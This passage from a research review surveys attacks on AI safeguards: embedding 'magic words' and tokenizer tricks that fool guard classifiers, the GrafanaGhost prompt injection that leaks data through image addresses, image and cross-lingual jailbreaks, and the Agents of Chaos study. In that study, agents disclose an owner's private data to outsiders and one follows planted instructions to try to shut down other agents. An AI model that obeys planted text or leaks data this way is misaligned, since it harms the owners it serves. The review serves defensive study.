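Here *e* is the embedding of a text and *m* is the average embedding of a large sample of texts. Subtracting *m* removes most of the shared component, and dividing by the length of the difference scales the result to length one. The subtraction must use *m* as it is, without first scaling it to length one.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. The horizontal axis is the shared direction, and a classifier scores each text by its height above that axis, which is the sine of the text's angle from the axis. The classifier blocks any text that scores 0.40 or more.

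| | Vector | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text at 30 degrees | (0.87, 0.50) | 0.50 | Blocked |
| Same text moved to 20 degrees by an added word | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.34 | Passed |
| Moved text after the repair, with m = (0.9, 0) | (0.12, 0.99) | 0.99 | Blocked |

In the last row, subtracting *m* from (0.94, 0.34) leaves (0.04, 0.34), which has a length of about 0.34. Dividing by that length gives a score of about 0.99. The added word moved the text mainly along the shared direction, and the repair removes most of that movement.

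The repair also magnifies small differences between harmless texts. In the same example, a harmless text at 10 degrees scores 0.17 before the repair and 0.90 after it, so the old threshold would now block it. A developer who applies the repair has to retrain the classifier or at least choose a new threshold.

In tests on sentence-t5-base, the repair recovered much or all of the lost AUC. It also raised the AUC on unaltered text, meaning that harmful and harmless texts became easier to separate. Liang and colleagues also tried standardisation, which subtracts the average and divides each coordinate by its spread. This gave little protection because ordinary texts vary little along the shared direction, and dividing by that small spread magnifies the effect of the magic word.

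They tested the repair only on sentence-t5-base and only against words they had found using the unrepaired embeddings. An attacker who knows about the repair could search for new words, and they did not measure how often that would succeed. They also suggest removing noisy tokens from the vocabulary, or resetting those tokens' values and fine-tuning the model.

Larger embedding models were also vulnerable. Words found using smaller models worked on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. The AUC of its prompt classifiers fell from 0.86–0.88 to as low as 0.43, and that of one of its answer classifiers fell to 0.24. An AUC below 0.5 means harmful texts usually score lower than harmless ones. Classifiers on two embedding models built on Mistral were less affected. Their lowest AUC was 0.63, compared with at least 0.94 on unaltered text.

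Liang and colleagues also show a dozen conversations in which commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, answered requests containing an added word. These are selected examples, and readers can't tell from them which safeguard failed. The word may have affected the chatbot itself rather than a classifier, which is a different failure.

Embedding-based guards can withstand some kinds of meaningless additions. *Reflex-Guard* caught all 60 harmful prompts that contained added token noise, giving them an average harm probability of 0.79. Researchers developed this kind of noise to attack language models, so the result doesn't cover words chosen to move an embedding. The guard caught none of 60 prompts that hid the request by restructuring it.

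### Words cut in the wrong place

A guard can also miss a word because its tokenizer splits the word into unhelpful pieces. WordPiece, a common method, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest. If its vocabulary lacked "nowhere", it might produce "now" and "here". Unigram chooses the most probable way to split the whole word, which could be "no" and "where". Byte pair encoding (BPE) starts from characters and joins them by rules learned in training.

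With WordPiece or BPE, a small spelling change can split a word that the guard associates with attacks into unfamiliar fragments. A person still recognises the word, and the protected model often does too. Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) tested this in *TokenBreak* on nine small classifiers, three each for prompt injection, spam and toxic language. The three classifiers for each task used different tokenizer types. Each classifier screened 1,000 malicious samples. The table gives the share of initially detected samples that the classifier missed after the spelling changed.

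| Task | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.1% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Spam | 4.3% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Toxic language | 25.3% | 76.1% | 0% |

The largest failures were in spam and toxicity filters, and prompt-injection detectors lost much less. The attack had a 0% success rate against the Unigram prompt-injection detector, but that detector caught only 35.6% of the unaltered samples. The WordPiece detector caught 58.8% and would still catch about 52% after the attack, so choosing by the attack's success rate alone would favor the weaker detector.

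Unigram can also fail in other ways. Schulz and colleagues mention another researcher's attack on Prompt Guard 2 and other guards that use Unigram tokenizers, but they say the altered text is often hard for the protected model to understand.

The paper's proposed defense puts a Unigram tokenizer in front of the classifier and maps its tokens to the classifier's vocabulary. Without retraining, this lowered the attack's average success rate from 33% to 13% across the six classifiers that used BPE or WordPiece. The rate fell from 11.9% to 0.2% for the WordPiece prompt-injection detector but barely changed for the BPE spam filter. All the samples were malicious, so the test doesn't measure whether the defense causes more false positives.

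Giving the guard the same tokenizer as the protected model might not be enough to stop these attacks. Many large language models use BPE themselves and still understand misspelled words, probably because they learned from far more text than a small guard did. Schulz and colleagues give two examples of this from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In one, the model responded to the original and altered requests in the same way, by refusing both, so its own training blocked the attack even though the altered request had got past the guard.

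### Six protection systems

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested products and open detectors from several vendors. They altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks using twelve methods that change characters and eight that change or misspell words. Most of these methods rewrite existing text instead of adding a string, but they exploit the same difference between what a guard detects and what the protected model understands.

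Two of the six systems were Protect AI detectors, version 1 from November 2023 and version 2 from April 2024. The others were Meta's first Prompt Guard, Microsoft's hosted Azure Prompt Shield, a detector from Vijil, and Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect. The table shows the share of prompt injections that each system missed. The last two columns are averages over all the methods of each kind.

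| System | Unaltered | Characters altered | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Protect AI version 1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Protect AI version 2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | 67.9% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| Vijil | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |

Nvidia's detector checks only for jailbreaks. It missed 12.8% of unaltered jailbreaks, 72.5% after character changes and 65.2% after word changes. Unlike most of the other detectors, it runs a classifier on ready-made embeddings.

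Hackett and colleagues define attack success as the share of altered samples that a guard labels harmless, so the rate includes samples that the guard would have missed anyway. Character changes had a success rate of 77.3% against Protect AI's first version and 70.4% against Meta's guard, but they added only about 16 percentage points to Protect AI's miss rate, compared with about 70 for Meta's. None of the systems did well against both character and word changes. Meta's guard resisted word changes far better than any other, while Protect AI's second version did best against character changes.

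Ordinary software can undo some character changes before the guard scores a text, for example by removing invisible characters or replacing unusual ones with their standard forms. Reflex-Guard similarly decoded a common text encoding before scoring and caught all 100 harmful prompts hidden that way. Word changes are harder to undo because the altered text is made of ordinary words.

Open guards can also help attackers against closed ones. Hackett and colleagues used the second version of Protect AI's guard to identify the words most likely to affect a verdict, then attacked Azure Prompt Shield, which returns no scores. On prompt injections, this made seven of the eight word-changing methods more successful, by a modest 1 to 10 percentage points or so. Keeping a guard's scores private therefore doesn't stop an attacker from learning about it from an open one.

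The study gives less evidence about harm to the protected model. A prompt that gets past the guard is useless to an attacker if the model can't interpret it. Hackett and colleagues checked whether altered prompts still worked, but they call for more rigorous measurement.

Some of the systems have changed. In this test, Protect AI's second version missed 20.3% of attacks with altered characters, down from 77.3% for the first. Meta has replaced the first Prompt Guard with Prompt Guard 2, which did better on Meta's private benchmark, as described above. Of the five guards Li and colleagues tested, it also rejected the fewest harmless prompts containing attack-related words. Those tests don't repeat Hackett and colleagues' attacks, so they don't show whether Meta fixed the weakness to altered characters. Microsoft can update its hosted service at any time, so the April 2025 figures may no longer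 describe it.

### Harmless text that triggers the guard

A string that the classifier associates with attacks can make it flag a harmless prompt as malicious. Schulz and Yeung demonstrated this on an open prompt-injection classifier by inserting such strings into natural-looking questions. They again give examples without an overall rate. Unlike ordinary false positives, which are accidental, an attacker can cause these deliberately and choose when they occur.

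Attackers can use strings that trigger false alerts to overwhelm human reviewers. Suppose a team can check 200 alerts a day and normally gets 200, of which 10 are real attacks. If an attacker adds 1,800 false alerts, the team can check only a tenth of the total and will find one real attack a day on average. The team could raise the guard's threshold to get fewer alerts, but then more real attacks would pass without an alert.

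An attacker can also use false alarms to lock out legitimate users. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that use adversarial text or corrupted fine-tuning to make a safeguard reject a victim's normal requests. Inspecting the victim's client software and configuration files can reveal adversarial text planted there. If the operator bans accounts after several blocked prompts, as in the earlier example, the attack could make an honest user lose their account.

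Altering a request can make a classifier more likely to flag it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, includes tests of Meta's Llama Guard 4 on clean and altered requests. Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of harmful requests in the clean set and 16% in the altered set, but its false positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. The alterations themselves seem to have triggered some of the flags, which helps against disguised attacks but also makes false alarms easier to produce.

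### Guards tested in 2026

Much of the evidence from 2025 concerns small, old or open classifiers, which researchers can download and study freely. Tests from 2026 include newer guards, though most are also small and open. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lengthened 100 malicious prompts without changing their meaning and sent them to nine lightweight guards. Five guards changed at least one verdict from malicious to harmless. Among those five, the share of prompts affected ranged from 8% to 92% and was highest for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2.

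The verdicts changed at average lengths of about 2,600 to 9,400 tokens, far beyond Prompt Guard 2's 512-token window. Since the original prompts were short and Prompt Guard 2 had flagged them, splitting long inputs, as Meta advises, should prevent many of these failures. The protection then depends on whether the company deploying the guard splits inputs correctly.

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found another cause, which affects guards that place untrusted text inside a written prompt. If the text imitates the prompt's layout, the guard may judge a harmless sentence supplied by the attacker instead of the actual request. Kanwat tested five open guards, including the smallest Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B. For each guard, at least one form of the attack caused it to clear 93% or more of the harmful items it normally flagged.

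Those figures use the strongest form for each guard, which Kanwat selected after seeing the results. A version chosen before the final test cleared between 72% and 100% of flagged items. Instructing the guard to disregard the request cleared far fewer, at most 7% on four guards and about 20% on Google's ShieldGemma. The guards were mostly not following the attacker's instructions, so telling them to ignore instructions in the text would not solve the problem.

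Training a guard against attacks on itself can help a great deal. *WARD* (2026), a defence for web-browsing agents, reports near-perfect recall in its developers' own test on malicious pages with added text aimed at the guard. Existing guards missed many more of these pages. Kanwat retrained Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard, to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. Attack success fell from 75% to less than 2%, even with wording kept out of the training data, and the AUC on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.01.

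An attacker who could see the retrained guard's scores and keep revising the text still got past it on 47 of 50 items. On 26 of those 47, adding harmless text that didn't imitate the guard's prompt also worked. Retraining had fixed most of the flaw that Kanwat targeted, but other kinds of added text could still change the verdict.

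## The GrafanaGhost case

In April 2026, the cybersecurity company Noma Security disclosed a way to make the AI assistant in Grafana, a widely used monitoring product, send a company's data to an outsider. Noma called it GrafanaGhost and reported that one ordinary word was enough to get past the model's refusal. Grafana Labs fixed a flaw but disputes much of Noma's description. The word reportedly changed how the protected model itself responded, in a commercial product with other defences, whereas the strings in the tests above changed the verdicts of separate classifiers.

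### What the assistant can reach

Grafana collects data from a company's systems and displays it in charts and dashboards. Engineers use it to check that servers and applications are working. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* also lists financial metrics and private customer records among the data Grafana typically holds. Grafana Assistant can answer questions about this data in plain language, manage dashboards and investigate faults.

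According to Grafana Labs' *Your data and security*, the assistant acts under the user's identity and can open only the dashboards and data sources that the user can. Ordinary software enforces this limit, which stops users from reaching colleagues' data through the assistant. The limit gives less protection against planted instructions, because if the assistant follows one while working for an administrator, it can use everything the administrator can see.

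Many Grafana customers were probably never exposed. Grafana Labs keeps the assistant off by default. It was available only in Grafana Cloud, the company's hosted service, until 21 April, when Grafana Labs (2026) announced that it would extend the assistant to customers' own servers.

### Noma's account

GrafanaGhost is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no account, only a way to get text into something the assistant will later read, such as a log (a running record of system events). In that text, the attacker instructs the assistant to display an image from the attacker's server and to include company data in the image's address.

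The image only gives the data a way out. To display a picture on a web page, a browser requests it from the server named in the picture's address. That address can contain extra text, which whoever runs the server can read. Noma says in SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* that the data leaks "the moment the system tries to display the image". The picture could be blank, because the assistant received the instruction as text. The case is therefore evidence about keyword injection, not about whether models obey instructions inside pictures.

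Earlier attacks had also leaked data through web addresses. Willison called an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products, in which private data was placed in a link's address and sent out when someone clicked the link. Browsers normally load images without a click.

CyberScoop names three protections that failed in Noma's test.

| Protection | Purpose | How it failed, according to Noma |
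|---|---|---|
| Check on image addresses | Block images from outside servers | Misread an outside address as safe |
| The model's refusal | Reject planted instructions | One word made the instruction look legitimate |
| Content security controls | Restrict the content a page can load | CyberScoop gives no separate explanation |

Of the three defenses that failed, only the model's refusal was a model-layer guardrail. The address check was ordinary code, and content security controls are usually fixed rules that a browser enforces. The attack needed all three to fail, so a sound address check would have blocked this route even after the model accepted the instruction. Noma reported that ordinary software failed alongside the guardrail, but Kiteworks used the case to argue that guardrails aren't real controls.

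The model refused Noma's first attempts. The researchers then studied how it handled different inputs until they found a word that made it treat the instruction as a routine request. Adaptive attackers work this way, and the guardrail would have passed a single test with the original wording. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* lists several keywords, while CyberScoop and SecurityWeek mention only one for this step, so it isn't clear that a single word was enough.

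None of these three articles gives a success rate or compares the same instruction with and without the word. A model that samples its answers might refuse a prompt four times and follow it the fifth time. If a researcher adds a word before the fifth attempt, the word will appear to have caused the change. Noma could rule this out by sending both versions many times and comparing the refusal rates. The articles also don't identify the model. Grafana Assistant uses several outside providers, including Anthropic and Google, so readers can't tell whether other products built on the same model have the same weakness.

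### Grafana Labs' account

Joe McManus, Grafana Labs' chief information security officer, denies that the attack was "zero-click" (needing no action from the victim) or that it could run silently, autonomously or in the background. In the statement that Hackread printed, he says a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had made the user aware of them. He found no reasonable way to trigger an exploit, but acknowledges that Noma's report revealed one issue in the code that displays images, which Grafana Labs quickly patched.

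McManus also says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the bug in the wild and that no data leaked from Grafana Cloud. Noma's researchers likewise told Underhill (2026), in *GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration*, that they had not observed the attack "as an active exploit in the wild".

Some accounts still described the case as a real theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *GrafanaGhost Exploit Bypasses AI Guardrails for Silent Data Exfiltration* reported that attackers had used the flaw to extract data. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration*, classified it as realised harm rather than a potential risk. A count of AI incidents based on such records would include a breach that neither company says happened.

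Noma disputed the denial. According to a short daily.dev summary of an article in Dark Reading, a security news site, Noma insisted that the attack took fewer than two steps and displayed no warning. The show notes for *Ghosted by Grafana* (2026), a CyberWire podcast episode from 23 May with Noma's Sasi Levi, again describe the attack as needing no user interaction.

Part of this dispute may be about what counts as interaction. SecurityWeek describes the attack as starting when a user interacts with a log entry, and the daily.dev summary mentions normal activity such as browsing logs. An engineer who opens a log has interacted with it, but hasn't agreed to anything risky. If the attack needed nothing more, "zero-click" was an exaggeration, but Grafana Labs' description was much less accurate. Different definitions of interaction can't explain the disagreement about the warning, because whether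 the assistant warned the user in Noma's test is a question of fact.

### Whether the guardrail worked

If Noma is right, the guardrail caught the obvious version of the attack but missed a reworded one. The user had no chance to intervene, so nothing else stopped the attack. A company would have been wrong to count the model's refusal as a security control.

If Grafana Labs is right, the guardrail detected the planted instruction and told the user about it, and many users would presumably have stopped there. But McManus's description implies that the assistant could eventually comply if the user kept insisting. In that case the guardrail worked as a warning, unlike a file permission, which blocks access however many times someone asks. It left the final decision to a person who might not have understood that displaying an image could send data to a stranger.

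Both companies could also have described their own tests accurately, since Grafana Labs may have tested different wording or the model's answers may have varied between runs. The model may have warned the user about most versions of the instruction but missed the version with the added word. Noma's account includes initial refusals, which resemble the behaviour McManus describes.

This matters more as the assistant becomes more independent. In July, Help Net Security's *Grafana Assistant expands with AI agents for investigations, automation, and observability* (2026) reported the general release of six AI features. Grafana Labs had earlier described one of them, Automations, as running routine actions without manual intervention. A Grafana Labs director said of the assistant, "it doesn't just advise; it acts". A warning can't protect a scheduled task if nobody is there to read it. The assistant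 would have to detect planted instructions reliably, and the task would have to stop when it finds one.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a complete record of Noma's successful test, including the planted text, everything the user typed, everything the assistant displayed, and the request that reached the outside server. Noma's demonstration video could show that the attack worked at least once, but repeated runs would be needed to establish how often the assistant warned the user or refused.

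Customers probably couldn't reconstruct such a session from Grafana's audit logs, which don't include full chat transcripts. Grafana Cloud does keep conversation history so the assistant can follow a thread, so Grafana Labs may have a record of what Noma's researchers typed and what the assistant answered. Publishing that record with Noma's consent could settle the question of the warning.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the original test, because the assistant depends on Grafana Labs' servers and the company has patched the flaw. They could still test whether adding the word makes the assistant more likely to follow a planted instruction, even if the image no longer loads. But a refusal now wouldn't prove that the model refused in April, because Grafana Labs or its model providers may have changed something since then.

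According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Noma said that Grafana's team helped validate the findings and then released a fix. This doesn't settle the question either, because Grafana Labs could have confirmed that the address check was faulty without agreeing that the whole attack would run unnoticed.

The outside experts quoted in the press coverage don't say they reproduced the attack. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that stealing data through displayed content is a well-known method. He doubts how well it would work against a hardened installation, where network controls might block the outgoing request. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio, also a security company, thinks companies should monitor what an agent does instead of concentrating on what people tell it. These comments are about the likely damage and how to defend against it, so they don't help much in deciding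 whether the assistant warned the user.

McManus's statement that no data leaked also needs evidence. If a user's browser requested the image directly from the attacker's server, the request might appear in the customer's network records but not in Grafana's. Grafana Labs could strengthen its claim by explaining which records it searched and what traces an attack would have left in them.

### What the repair shows

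Grafana Labs says it patched the image renderer in its Markdown component. Markdown is a simple way to format text, and it lets an assistant's answer include an image by giving the image's address. The renderer displays the image at that address. It is ordinary code and doesn't interpret the planted instruction.

If the renderer correctly refuses every outside address, an attacker cannot send data out through an image, however the prompt is worded. Developers can check this by trying different ways of writing an outside address, which is easier than testing a retrained model against every rewording. Patching the renderer was a sensible first step whichever company is right about the warning.

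Grafana Labs had good reason to fix the address check even if the model always warned users, so the repair doesn't prove that the guardrail failed. It also doesn't prove that the guardrail was useless, because until the patch the guardrail may have been the only protection still able to stop the attack.

Blocking the image also doesn't change how the assistant handles planted text. An attacker might still get it to give an engineer a false explanation for an outage, or to alter a dashboard the engineer can edit. Neither attack would need a connection to an outside server. Grafana Labs' public statement mentions no change to the model or its instructions, so customers can't assume that the word no longer bypasses the model's guardrails.

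### A refused question and a forwarded email

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides better-documented examples of refusals that depend on wording. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools such as email, files and messaging. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too. Some ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and others on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

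One agent, Jarvis, ran on Kimi K2.5 and managed a fictional owner's mailbox. The team placed an invented Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in ordinary emails. According to the study's summary, Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number from someone who was not its owner. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis disclosed everything in it, including the Social Security number.

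The detailed account differs slightly from this summary. In it, the researcher claimed to have an urgent deadline and asked for a list of recent emails, then for the text and a summary of each. Jarvis returned the Social Security number and the bank details unredacted. The account doesn't describe the direct request that Jarvis refused, but it mentions that Jarvis had declined to send some information, such as the Social Security number, while the team was preparing the mailbox, so the team sent it manually. The disclosure is therefore better documented than the contrast between the two requests, though Shapira and colleagues link to logs that readers can check.

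The requester had no right to read the owner's mail, whether or not he mentioned the number. If the summary is accurate, Jarvis reacted to the sensitive item when the request named it, but not when it was part of an email. In GrafanaGhost, adding a word reportedly made a request look legitimate, whereas here the requester only had to leave out the words that made his request look suspicious.

The same researcher later claimed that the bank account number in an email was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct it by editing the stored email directly. Although Jarvis had already given away the information, it recognised this request as improper and refused, despite several attempts to persuade it.

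An attack on another agent, Ash, more closely resembles Noma's search for a working word. A researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, then planted harmful instructions there. Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the instruction, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Among other things, it tried to get other agents to shut down. Explaining refusals makes an agent more useful to honest people, but here the explanations also helped the attacker.

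### The attempts that failed

*Agents of Chaos* also describes an agent that refused every one of a researcher's injection attempts. The researcher tried an encoded message, false claims that the safety settings were off, and text formatted to look like system commands. The agent decoded the message and refused to pass it on. It also refused more than 14 variations of the fake commands. The account doesn't name the agent, so the case can't be used to compare it with Jarvis or to compare the two models.

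The series included an instruction inside an image. The case summary refers to "images", but the detailed account describes only one, a picture of a note pinned to a corkboard. The agent read the note but refused to follow the instruction, correctly identifying it as a version of the earlier text attack.

An exploratory study like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. One disclosed Social Security number shows that an agent with that setup can disclose one. Shapira and colleagues say they didn't try to estimate failure rates. They also didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

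The refusals are weaker evidence than the failures. If an agent complied with 10% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would still refuse 14 in a row about 23% of the time. Variations on one idea are probably not independent, so the run of refusals is even less informative. In the study, several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, which shows the danger of stopping too early.

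The setup also limits what the study can show about commercial products. The team gave the agents unrestricted access to the command line and let outsiders message them, against OpenClaw's security advice. Tighter permissions could have reduced the damage from the same mistakes, but they wouldn't necessarily make an agent better at recognising a reworded harmful request.

The agent refused the image in a single test, after it had already rejected the same attack as text. Seeing the text first may have made the image easier to recognise as an attack. A fairer test would show this image and many others to agents that had not seen the text version.

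## Whether safety training on text covers words in images

A model that refuses a typed request often refuses the same request in a picture, but not always. In tests from 2025 and 2026, moving the request into a picture made attacks much more successful on some models, made little difference on others, and in a few cases made them less successful. These attacks are jailbreaks, in which the user uploads the picture.

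### A label on an apple

In 2021, OpenAI researchers showed that a written label could override what an image classifier recognised. They stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, the picture-and-text system, classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and writing in a picture is often a good clue to its caption, so CLIP probably learned to give writing a lot of weight.

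Text in an image can cause more harm with a chat model than a misnamed apple, because the model can carry out a request it reads. In 2023, Gong and colleagues introduced FigStep, which puts forbidden requests into pictures of text. Chat models answered some of these requests even though they refused them as typed text. Unlike CLIP, which had mistaken a label for the object under it, these models read the words correctly but didn't refuse.

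FigStep still works on some recent models. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested it on six recent models in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, using requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful tasks. With five tries per request, it succeeded on 49.1% of requests to Qwen3-VL-235B and 45.9% to Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 3.8% to GPT-5.2. It succeeded on 10% or 11% of requests to each of the other three models.

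One of those three was Qwen3-VL-32B, the smaller Qwen model, which answered 11.3% of the FigStep requests and 37.7% of those that used another published method of putting words into pictures. So a developer that trains a model to refuse one well-known format can't assume it will refuse another. The comparison doesn't include the same requests as plain text, so it doesn't measure how much the pictures helped.

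### Why refusal might not carry over

The usual explanation is that developers teach refusal mostly with typed examples. They adjust the model's weights until the text vectors of a forbidden request lead to a refusal. A picture of the same words produces different vectors. The model can often still interpret the words, but if its refusal training included few pictures, these vectors may not trigger a refusal.

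Azulay and colleagues call the resulting difference a "cross-modality alignment gap". It is an example of a more general problem, in which a model can handle more kinds of input than its safety training covered.

A reasonable objection to this explanation is that picture vectors and text vectors pass through the same later layers of the language model. If those layers turn both into the same internal representation of, say, forging a passport, a refusal that depends on that representation should follow in either case. Safety training on text alone would then also cover pictures. Whether it does depends on when the model selects a refusal and how much of the request it has interpreted by then.

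Azulay and colleagues examined the internal activity of models shown pictures in which something harmless replaced a harmful object, but the rest of the scene still implied the original. In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, words for the harmful object ranked high, so the model had apparently inferred it. In a separate analysis, activity linked to refusing was much weaker in the late layers for these pictures than for openly harmful ones. The researchers suggest that the safety check may come before the model has put the meaning together.

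They describe these results as preliminary. The analysis also compares disguised pictures with undisguised ones, so it may explain why a disguise works but not why a picture of plain words has a different effect from typed words.

### How far a picture lies from its own words

Two researchers at Cisco, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, measured how far apart a picture and its typed words are. They used embedding models that turn pictures and text into vectors in one shared space, and calculated

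d = | i/|i| − t/|t| |

where *i* is the vector for the picture and *t* is the vector for the typed request. This distance is another way of writing the cosine similarity described earlier, since d² = 2 − 2 cos θ. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles.

The researchers turned 1,000 harmful prompts into pictures of black text on white, in twelve font sizes, and blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded some of the pictures. They sent both the pictures and the typed prompts to four models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table gives the attack success rate for some of these conditions.

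| Form of the request | Distance | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | – | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Picture, clear text | 1.115 | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Picture, heavily blurred text | 1.244 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Picture, tiny text | 1.265 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |

Even the clear pictures have embeddings far from those of the words they show. A distance of 1.115 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.38, and 1.265 to 0.20.

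Attacks succeeded less often as embedding distance grew. Across the font sizes, the correlation between attack success and distance ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the model under attack and the embedding model. In a straight-line fit, distance would account for 51% to 87% of the variation in success between font sizes. Each correlation is based on only twelve averages, one for each size.

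In these correlations, the pictures farthest from typed text succeeded least often, probably because the model couldn't read them. This contradicts the simple version of the usual explanation, that models fail to refuse because pictures lie far from typed text. Tiny or blurred text is both far from its typed words and hard to read, so readability alone could produce the whole correlation, even if the model refused the same share of the requests it could read at every distance.

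It helps to split the success rate into two parts:

success rate = share of requests the model reads × share it answers among those it reads

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests when they are typed. If the requests are shown as images instead, and the model can read only half of them and answers 16% of those, it answers 8% overall. Images then look safer than typed text, even though the model refuses less often when it can read the request in the image.

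The same formula suggests that GPT-4o was stricter with pictures. It answered 35.6% of the typed requests and 7.7% of those in clear pictures. If it was equally strict with both, it read only about 22% of the clear pictures. The figure for Claude is 35%. Both seem too low for plain black text on white, so the two models probably refused more often when the words came in a picture, or responded in some other way, such as by describing it. The figures for Mistral and Qwen are 87% and 99%, which give much less reason to suspect a difference.

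Claude also answered more requests in small but legible text (21.6%) than in larger text (16.4%), although the larger text was closer to the typed words. This is consistent with the idea that an image must be close enough to the typed words for the model to read it, but that the request becomes easier to recognise as forbidden as the image gets closer still. However, this is a single comparison on one model.

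Balakrishnan and Mendapara then tested whether distance has an effect of its own. They took 50 requests that GPT-4o and Claude had both answered as text but not as degraded pictures, and made small changes to the pictures that brought them closer to their typed words. When the text was tiny, GPT-4o had failed to read 35 of the 50 pictures and refused 10. After the changes, it failed to read only 10 but refused 28, and the attack succeeded once. Here the smaller distance mostly made the text readable, and GPT-4o's refusal training then led it to refuse more of the requests.

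On rotated text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19 of the 50 and the attack succeeded 11 times, which is some evidence of weaker refusal. But the researchers had picked requests that failed at first, so the success rate could only rise from zero, and sending the same pictures again might have produced a few successes by chance. They don't report a control with random changes of the same size, which would help separate the effect of distance from that of disturbing the picture. On Mistral, which had answered most of these requests from the start, the changes sometimes made the attack less successful.

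### The same questions, typed and pictured

Derner and Batistič (2025) ran a more direct comparison in *Beyond Words*, a paper for a workshop on language model security. They gave three models harmful questions from AttaQ, a public collection, with each question both typed and shown as a picture of plain text. They tested each version alone and after a system prompt with instructions to disregard the model's safety rules. They translated the questions from English into six other languages and ran the test on three samples of 140 questions. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had refused.

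The table gives the attack success rates without the added system prompt for English and for Slovenian, where the gap was among the largest.

| Model | English, typed | English, picture | Slovenian, typed | Slovenian, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% | 5% | 2% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% | 4% | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 2% | 3% | 9% | 29% |

Models answered harmful questions more often when the questions were in pictures than when they were typed in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and language. The two exceptions were both with Llama 4 Scout, which answered at the same rate in German and answered fewer questions from pictures in English. Averaged over the seven languages, moving the question into a picture raised the success rate from about 1% to 16% on GPT-4.1 mini, from 5% to 10% on Llama 4 Scout, and from 3% to 12% on Qwen2-VL.

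The models mostly refused questions typed in Slovenian and questions shown as pictures of English text, so the large gap came from combining Slovenian with pictures, not from either alone. A likely reason is that developers' safety training includes plenty of English, some Slovenian and some pictures of English text, but hardly any pictures of Slovenian text. Derner and Batistič didn't examine the training data, so this remains a guess. Poor translation is a less convincing explanation because the typed and pictured questions had the same wording, although a model might handle an awkward sentence worse when reading it from a picture.

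An English test of picture safety would be misleading for a company whose staff or customers write in Slovenian, Czech or Valencian. GPT-4.1 mini went from 1% to 32% in Valencian.

The system prompt that was meant to break the safety rules did not always help the attack. It raised the average success rate of typed questions on Llama 4 Scout from about 5% to 12%, but lowered the success rate of pictures on GPT-4.1 mini in six of the seven languages and left it unchanged in Slovenian. Derner and Batistič suggest that the prompt sometimes set off safety behaviour that the picture alone did not. This is plausible, because refusal training covers typed orders to ignore the rules.

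These results seem to conflict with Cisco's, because pictures helped the attacker in Derner and Batistič's test but hindered the attacker in the Cisco study. The success rates of typed prompts may partly explain the difference. They were 1% to 11% in Derner and Batistič's test, which left little room for pictures to do worse, and 36% to 85% in the Cisco study, which left much more. Such high rates also suggest that the Cisco study used milder prompts or a judge that counted answers as successes more readily. The Cisco study also tested different models, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into one estimate of the gap between typed prompts and pictures.

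### Requests in code

The requests in these tests appeared in the picture as plain, readable words. Azulay and colleagues instead hid the request, so the model had to work it out before answering. They devised four visual methods, each with a typed counterpart, which should show how much of the effect comes from using an image and how much from hiding the request.

Their best-matched pair is two versions of the same cipher, one in pictures and one in typed characters, with the same instructions. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that each model answered after one try and after up to five.

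| Model | Typed, one try | Visual, one try | Typed, five tries | Visual, five tries |
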